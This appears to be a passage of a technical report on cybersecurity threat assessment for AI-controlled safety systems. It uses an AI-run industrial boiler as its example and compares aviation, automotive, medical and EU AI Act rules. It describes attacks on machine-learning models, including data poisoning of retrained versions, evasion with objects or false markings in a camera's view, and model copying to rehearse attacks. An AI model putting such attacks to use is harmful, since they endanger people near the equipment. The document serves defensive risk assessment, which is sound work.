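| Unauthorised modification of information or an aircraft interface | Arguable. The painter changes the scene, but nothing stored or sent inside the aircraft |
| Includes forged data | Arguable. The marking is false, but the camera records it accurately |
| Excludes physical attacks | Arguable. Painting is a physical act, but nobody touches the aircraft |
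| Excludes electromagnetic disturbance | Does not apply. A laser that dazzled the camera would probably be excluded here |

There is a reasonable case for including false markings that deceive a camera. The FAA's examples of excluded physical threats are improper maintenance, contaminated fuel and cut wires, all of which require access to the aircraft. The FAA also lists GPS data as a source of vulnerability, and a false GPS signal deceives a working receiver much as a false marking deceives a working camera.

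The word "electronic" counts against including the painted marking. The FAA lists ten sources of vulnerability, and every one is software, a device, a network or a stream of digital data. RTCA leaves the safety effects of physical attacks to aviation security, which covers things like airport fences and passenger screening. The more natural reading therefore excludes the painted marking, although an authority could decide otherwise. Inserting the same false picture into the aircraft's data network would clearly be in scope, even though the landing system might make the same mistake in both cases.

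If the marking is out of scope, the airport's guards are responsible for it, and they may not know that a stripe of paint can affect an aircraft. The applicant should ask the authority early whether the marking is in scope and record the answer. It would also be sensible to include misleading markings in the ordinary safety assessment, because old paint or temporary lines during runway repairs could cause the same error by accident.

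### EASA's proposal for AI

EASA's proposed AI rules may bring such attacks into scope by another route. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The proposal would require a risk assessment, evidence of robustness, traceable data and monitoring in service. In *Navigating the Runway*, from the trade publisher Halldale, EASA said that certified systems would not be allowed to keep learning during operation. Developers would retrain them offline and introduce each new version through a documented change process. An attacker then couldn't alter a model directly through what it senses in flight, but could still corrupt the recordings that developers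 use for the next version, so the data would still need protection.

EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking, names Issue 02 of an earlier concept paper as its starting point. That concept paper is the technical basis for security, and EASA adjusts its information-security objectives to the level of risk. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they protected their datasets, and how they detect and manage cyber threats and misuse after deployment. These questions would cover poisoning and evasion without naming either, so an applicant unfamiliar with evasion might describe only passwords and firewalls.

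The proposal is not yet a rule that an applicant can be certified against. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to connect the general framework to the existing aviation regulations. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* showed no such notice in May, and the September conference paper mentions only the first. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposed issue extends the guidance to systems that learn by trial and error, and to operations where the human user is remote or absent.

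EASA's separate information security rules, called Part-IS, are already in force. EASA lists starting dates of 16 October 2025 for one regulation and 22 February 2026 for the other. The rules cover how an organisation manages its information security, not aircraft design, so they may help protect the training data a developer holds.

### What industrial standards require

The boiler needs different standards. IEC 61511 covers safety systems in the process industries, and since its 2016 edition it has required a security risk assessment of them. The assessment must describe the threats that could exploit a weakness, their likelihood and consequences, and any further protection needed. It covers both deliberate attacks and human errors, from design to maintenance. The boiler's assessment would cover the pressure cut-off and everything connected to it, but not the flame model, which isn't part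 of the safety system.

IEC 62443 is a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, and one part of it, 62443-3-2, sets out the risk assessment. The engineer divides the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the connections between them. Each zone then gets a target security level according to the attacker it should withstand:

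| Level | The attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes a breach casually or by accident |
| 2 | Someone acting deliberately with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | Someone with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of control systems |
| 4 | Someone with sophisticated means, extensive resources and knowledge of control systems |

These levels avoid the problem with failure rates because they describe an attacker's ability, not how often attacks happen. But AI may let less skilled attackers reach higher levels. The intruder at the Mexican water utility had shown no real knowledge of control systems, and AI supplied some of it. A boiler owner who chose level 2 because local attackers lacked specialist skills should check whether that is still a good reason.

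Neither standard lists attacks on learning algorithms. The boiler's engineer could follow both correctly, put the controller and the data store in well-protected zones, and still overlook an object in front of the camera.

### Article 15 and its draft standard

The AI Act fills much of this gap by naming the attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures against five things:

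- Data poisoning.
- Model poisoning, which here means manipulating ready-made components used in training.
- Adversarial examples or model evasion.
- Confidentiality attacks.
- Model flaws.

A boiler controller could well be high-risk. The Act covers AI used as a safety component in certain products, including pressure equipment, if those products need an outside assessment before sale. The Act leaves the detailed requirements for cars and aircraft to their own regulators, which is why EASA is writing a separate set.

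The European standards bodies are turning Article 15 into a procedure engineers can follow. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft from May 2026, starts with the system's circumstances and then covers its vulnerabilities, threats and risks. For each of the five items, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. Separate clauses cover testing for poisoning, adversarial inputs and confidentiality, and what testers should assume the attacker knows. The provider must document the threats, measures and tests, which produces a record close to the trace for the boiler's false flame.

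The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" compared with a typical one. A bright lamp in front of the flame camera is a large change, so it would not qualify, even though it may work better than a subtle pattern. The lamp does count as model evasion, which the draft defines more broadly, with no limit on the size of the change. A supplier who tested only against small changes would therefore have covered only one of the two attacks in the heading.

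CEN-CENELEC deals only with problems specific to AI and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. The boiler therefore needs several documents at once:

| Threat to the boiler | IEC 61511 | IEC 62443 | Article 15 and prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object in view passes for a flame | No | Doubtful | Yes, as evasion |
| An intruder forges the flame picture | No | Yes | Yes, as evasion |
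| Altered records teach the next model something wrong | No | The intrusion, but not what the model learns | Yes, as data poisoning |
| Someone copies the model to rehearse | No | The intrusion, but not reconstruction from the model's answers | Yes, as a confidentiality attack |
| Someone stops the pressure cut-off from working | Yes | Yes | No |
| A false flame report and an accurate low temperature keep fuel flowing | No | No | Only the false report |

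If the owner makes the ultraviolet flame detector part of the safety system, IEC 61511 also covers attacks on that detector. The last row stays incomplete because none of these documents would necessarily lead an engineer to notice that the controller adds fuel when the temperature falls. A good safety analysis should find this behavior, but it may treat a false flame report as too rare to matter.

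The Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, with an extra year for AI in products such as pressure equipment. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, sets later deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The 2028 date is the one for the boiler's supplier to plan around, after checking it against the current consolidated text of the Act.

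CEN-CENELEC's draft has been out for formal comment since 7 May 2026, and the finished standard is listed for publication on 12 January 2027. Following the draft does not yet give a supplier any legal advantage. Once the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, a supplier who follows it can presume that the product meets the Act's matching requirements.

### For and against fixed official lists

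The best argument for a fixed list is that it sets a minimum. The students who used STRIDE overlooked most of the relevant threats even though they had a catalogue. If an authority had made them answer every entry, they might still have misjudged some threats, but it would have been harder to skip any. A list also protects a careful security engineer from a manager who wants to save money, because a manufacturer that leaves out a listed vehicle threat can lose its approval.

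A fixed list also makes review easier, because an authority can compare two manufacturers' answers to the same entry. Countries that apply Regulation 155 also have to tell each other what methods and criteria they use. The FAA makes a related argument that writing special conditions separately for each project can lead to requirements that differ between aircraft and between countries, which adds cost and time. But the FAA's proposed rule has no list of attacks, so its argument supports a common rule more than a fixed list.

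Critics reply that a list encourages people to fill in boxes. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) argues that the gap between general principles and tested evidence "encourages static checklist-style compliance". EASA similarly advises authorities to consider its themes for trustworthy AI together and not as "separate checklists". Under entry 12.3 in the vehicle rules, for example, a manufacturer could install a secure update process, truthfully record the listed defence, and still deliver a poisoned model to every car.

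Official lists also change slowly. In September 2026, a UN working party adopted a draft that only clarifies the scope of Regulation 155, and the vote on it is due in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026). The group was also discussing vehicles built in several stages and software identification. If someone proposed an entry for altered road signs tomorrow, manufacturers would probably design several new models before it took effect.

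The objection is weaker against a list that comes with a duty to look for other threats than against a list alone. UNECE imposes that duty, and CEN-CENELEC's draft has its own process for identifying threats. Neither can ensure that the reviewer checks the open-ended part as carefully as the numbered part. An authority could help by asking each applicant for the worst threat they found outside the official list and the test that covers it, since an applicant who has no answer probably hasn't looked very hard.

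It is better to build the threat list from the boiler first and match it to the official headings afterwards. If the boiler's engineer starts with Article 15 and writes one paragraph under each heading, the list will look complete without mentioning the fuel valve. Entries that match no heading should stay on the list with a defence and a test, even if no authority will ask to see them.

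## Keeping the list valid after approval

An authority approves a particular design on the evidence available at the time, so the approval does not account for later changes to the design or the threats. Suppose it approved the boiler in January 2026. By December, MITRE had released two new versions of ATT&CK, US agencies had twice warned of attacks on industrial controllers, and the supplier had retrained the model on another year of readings.

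Reopening the whole assessment after every change would cost too much, and most changes don't matter. If MITRE renames a technique, for example, the engineer only has to correct a reference. But the original judgement of risk may now be wrong if an attack becomes easier or the supplier retrains the model.

### Nine withdrawn techniques

A list drawn up in January would cite version 18.1 of ATT&CK, which MITRE's *Version History* shows as current until 27 April. Version 19 came out the next day. In it, MITRE withdrew nine techniques from the ICS matrix and replaced each with a sub-technique:

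| Old number | Withdrawn technique | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| T0803 | Block Command Message | Block Operational Technology Message: Command Message |
| T0804 | Block Reporting Message | Block Operational Technology Message: Reporting Message |
| T0805 | Block Serial COM | Block Communications: Serial COM |
| T0812 | Default Credentials | Insecure Credentials: Default Credentials |
| T0839 | Module Firmware | Modify Firmware: Module Firmware |
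| T0855 | Unauthorized Command Message | Unauthorized Message: Command Message |
| T0856 | Spoof Reporting Message | Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message |
| T0857 | System Firmware | Modify Firmware: System Firmware |
| T0891 | Hardcoded Credentials | Insecure Credentials: Hardcoded Credentials |

In January, four of the eight threats that the ICS matrix produced for the boiler would have had one of these old names. For example, the entry for the false command that closes the air damper would have cited T0855, the number in MITRE's *Unauthorized Command Message* (2020). That number is now T1692.001. The change doesn't affect how dangerous the boiler is, but a script that looks up each number in the current release might find nothing and drop the threat.

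MITRE calls these nine entries "revoked", meaning that another entry replaces each one. A "deprecated" entry has no replacement. Version 20 also deprecated some ICS techniques, and an engineer who had cited one would have no new entry to map it to. The attack may still work on the boiler, so the engineer should keep the threat on the list and describe it in their own words.

Some changes are easy to miss because the existing entry's number stays the same. MITRE's *April 2026 ICS Updates* (2026) lists three new sub-techniques under Program Download, the entry that covers replacing the boiler's model file, but no change to Program Download itself. An engineer who checked only the entries already on the list would miss the new sub-techniques.

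Software can do much of the checking. *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) describes two free tools from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense. One shows what changed between any two versions of ATT&CK. The other takes a team's existing references and flags those whose entries have changed. It shows whether the change was to the number, name, description or recommended defences, but someone still has to decide whether a new description matters for the boiler.

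### Monthly releases

MITRE updates ATT&CK about twice a year, so it would release about 40 versions during a boiler's 20-year life. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS moved to monthly releases in 2026, which would mean 240 over the same period. If an authority took six months to review an application, the list would be about six ATLAS releases out of date by the time it decided.

MITRE's faster releases are good for defenders. The supplier can base the application on one version and keep a separate record of later changes. Most recent additions concern language models and agents, so in many months none of the changes would be relevant to the boiler.

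MITRE includes each technique's maturity rating in the ATLAS data file, so a simple script could compare two releases and report any technique that has moved from "feasible" to "demonstrated" or from "demonstrated" to "realised". A new rating is a reason to review a threat, though not necessarily to change its score.

### Cars: continual monitoring and a three-year certificate

UN Regulation 155 deals with change partly by approving the manufacturer as well as the vehicle. Before a vehicle type can get approval, the manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, meaning its procedures for finding and handling risks. The certificate lasts at most three years. If it expires or the authority withdraws it, the authority treats this as a change to the vehicle's approval and may withdraw that approval too.

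The manufacturer must monitor threats continually, including threats to cars already on the road, and keep its risk assessment current. It must deal with threats that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe", which UNECE does not define. At least once a year, it must report new attacks to the authority and confirm that its defences still work. These duties continue after production ends, until no vehicle of that type is in use.

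The manufacturer must also notify the authority of any change to the vehicle that affects its cybersecurity performance or the documents required for approval. The authority then either accepts that the existing approval still covers the vehicle or assesses the vehicle further, with new tests if necessary.

It is unclear whether retraining a model counts as such a modification. A new version of a sign detector may be easier or harder to fool with a patch, which arguably affects cybersecurity performance. A manufacturer could reply that the network, the interfaces and the update process are unchanged. Describing the model's version and attack tests in the risk assessment would be safer, because retraining would then change a required document and the manufacturer would have to notify the authority.

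### Aircraft: new connections and unforeseen threats

In its guidance on aircraft security, EASA asks the applicant for instructions for keeping the defences effective in service. Operators should report security events to the designer. The designer should assess threats that the earlier assessment did not foresee, and notify operators and the authority of any that are unacceptable. A new kind of attack can therefore reopen the assessment even if the aircraft has not changed.

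EASA's *AMC/GM to Part 21* (2020) explains when security makes a design change "major", which brings closer scrutiny from the authority. A change is major if it could allow unauthorised electronic access and create an unsafe condition that needs a defence. One example is a new digital connection between a closed network, such as the one that controls the aircraft, and a more open one, such as the airline's information services. A one-way link out of the closed network is exempt if the applicant has verified that no known attack can reverse it.

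For the boiler, the same rule would exempt a one-way link that sends records to the supplier, but not the connection that brings back new versions of the model. That distinction is sensible for ordinary intrusion, but none of EASA's examples covers a model that behaves differently because it was trained on altered data and that arrives through an approved connection. EASA does not present the examples as complete, so an applicant could still classify retraining as major. EASA's proposed AI rules would require a documented change process for each retrained version.

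Part-IS adds duties for the organisations around the aircraft. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/203* (2023), one of the two regulations behind Part-IS, requires an organisation to review its risk assessment when its systems, its connections with other organisations or its knowledge of the risks change, and when it learns something from an incident. According to EASA's *FAQ n.139296* (2025), a certified aircraft will be an important part of what an airline has to cover, and Part-IS adds to the procedures that came with the aircraft's certification. For example, an airline might have to review its risk assessment when its maintenance network changes, even if the manufacturer does not.

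### Medical devices: agreeing on changes in advance

The FDA can authorise some future changes to an AI-enabled medical device when it authorises the device itself. Under its final guidance of December 2024, the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Any other change needs a new application if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

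For example, the maker of an insulin-dosing app might agree with the FDA to retrain its model on new patients' data once a year and release the result only if it performs at least as well as the old version on a fixed set of tests. The FDA would have examined the tests beforehand, and the maker would save months of review.

A version with targeted poisoning could still meet every requirement in such a plan, and the manufacturer could release it without breaking the agreement. The plan should therefore also cover where the new data comes from and the conditions an attacker would be most likely to target.

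A change plan covers changes to the device, not new attacks on it. US law addresses new attacks separately. Since 2023, it has required makers of internet-capable devices to submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after sale, and to release regular updates, with faster ones for critical flaws.

| Scheme | Change to the product that triggers an assessment | Change in the threat that triggers one |
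|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | A modification that affects cybersecurity performance or required documents | A new threat or weakness found through monitoring |
| EASA's aircraft guidance | A design change, with closer scrutiny if it is major | A threat that the earlier assessment did not foresee |
| Part-IS | A change in the organisation's systems or connections | New knowledge about the risks, or lessons from an incident |
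| FDA change plan | A significant change outside the plan | None in the plan itself; a separate law requires monitoring |

The boiler's owner could adopt the vehicle rules' monitoring, aviation's attention to new connections, and the FDA's agreed tests for retraining.

### A procedure for the boiler

The engineer can set this up when the list is first finished:

1. Record the exact version of each framework, such as ATT&CK 18.1 or the 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy, and save the text of every entry cited.
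2. Describe each threat in plain words, including the dangerous command, so that the entry still makes sense if its number disappears.
3. Write down the assumption that made the risk acceptable.
4. Name the event that would make the assumption doubtful and the person most likely to notice it.
5. When that event happens, rescore every threat that depends on the assumption, then record the decision and the date.

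| Threat | Assumption | What reopens it | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object in view passes for a flame | The ultraviolet detector has no software and cuts off the fuel by itself | Someone replaces the detector or the camera | Maintenance technician |
| Shifted timings teach the model to add fuel before air | The supplier compares the training data with the factory's own log | The supplier retrains the model | Supplier's data scientist |
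| A false command closes the air damper | The attack needs an expert with specialised equipment | MITRE or a government agency reports an easier method | Security engineer |
| Someone poses as the supplier and sends a harmful model | Only one connection can deliver a new version | Anyone adds a connection | Network administrator |

The third step is the most important because the people who make a change often don't know which threats it affects. Suppose the ultraviolet detector wears out and the manufacturer now sells only a version with remote diagnostics. The technician treats the replacement as routine, but the new detector has software and a network connection, so an intruder who forges the flame picture might also be able to disable the detector from the same computer.

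Retraining reopens the threat of misleading inputs as well as the threat of poisoned data. An object that did not fool the old model may fool the new one, so the supplier should repeat the tests with misleading pictures even if the training data is clean.

### One change, from report to decision

In January the engineer scored the false damper command at 21 points, which meant low feasibility. Carbon monoxide could kill someone, so the impact was severe and the risk was 3. The owner had decided to accept a risk of 3 but not 4.

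MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* (2026), updated on 13 October, includes a campaign against water systems earlier in the year. The attackers sent unauthorised commands to several victims' controllers using ordinary programming software from Rockwell, Schneider and Siemens. The maturity rating on the boiler's list was already "realised", because intruders had sent false commands to Ukrainian substations in 2015. But the assumption about specialised equipment no longer holds, and a team that watched only for a new rating would have missed that change.

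The January score may have understated the threat even at the time, since attackers in Ukraine had used a victim's own control software in 2022. The engineer now rescores the threat and tries two defences. The first is an allowlist, which makes the damper accept commands only from approved computers, so the attacker would have to take over one of those. The second is to remove the permanent connection into the control network.

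| Factor | January | October | With an allowlist | With both defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Equipment | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **21** | **11** | **17** | **23** |
| **Feasibility** | **Low** | **High** | **Medium** | **Low** |
| **Risk** | **3** | **5** | **4** | **3** |

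The owner keeps the scores in the table because attackers have now used programming software from three manufacturers. An analyst could argue that this software still counts as specialised equipment, which would raise the October total to 15 and lower the risk to 4. That risk would still be too high for the owner, but adding the allowlist alone would then be enough, because the total would rise to 21 and the risk would fall to 3.

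The owner adopts both defences within a week. Until they are in place, the owner runs the boiler on its fixed-rule fallback controller, having first checked that the fallback does not accept the same false commands. At the next planned shutdown, the owner also installs the mechanical link between the fuel valve and the air damper. A false command that closes the damper will then also close the fuel valve, so the factory will lose steam instead of filling a room with carbon monoxide.

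Adding the link also changes the approved boiler. The model learned to control a valve and a damper that moved independently, so the supplier has to test the model again with the link in place. The owner should ask the authority whether the approval still applies.

### Should an approved model stay frozen?

One reason to freeze the model is that the approval evidence then still describes the version in use. Each retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the data and can introduce mistakes in rare conditions that the tests don't cover. If the current version has run safely for years, operators also have some reason to distrust a new one with little operating history.

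The case against freezing a model is that someone who has copied it can keep searching for an image that fools it, then use that image for years on every boiler with the same version. Suppose 1,000 boilers share a dangerous flaw. If approval of the correction takes nine months, they will be exposed for a total of 750 boiler-years. If a pre-agreed plan cuts the wait to two weeks, the total falls to about 38. A frozen model can also become less accurate as the boiler ages.

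Retraining is a weaker defence than this suggests, because an image that fools the old version may well fool the new one too. The mechanical link and a software-free flame detector would provide protection with either version, and the owner can add them without changing the model.

It makes sense to freeze the model between approved releases while allowing faster changes around it. The owner could agree with the authority on a short list of emergency measures, such as blocking a connection, lowering the maximum fuel flow or switching to the fallback controller. These measures restrict what the model can do, so they should need only a quick check when used, but they still need testing in advance because a lower fuel flow could put out the flame and a needless shutdown is also risky. A change that gives the model more control should wait for a full review.
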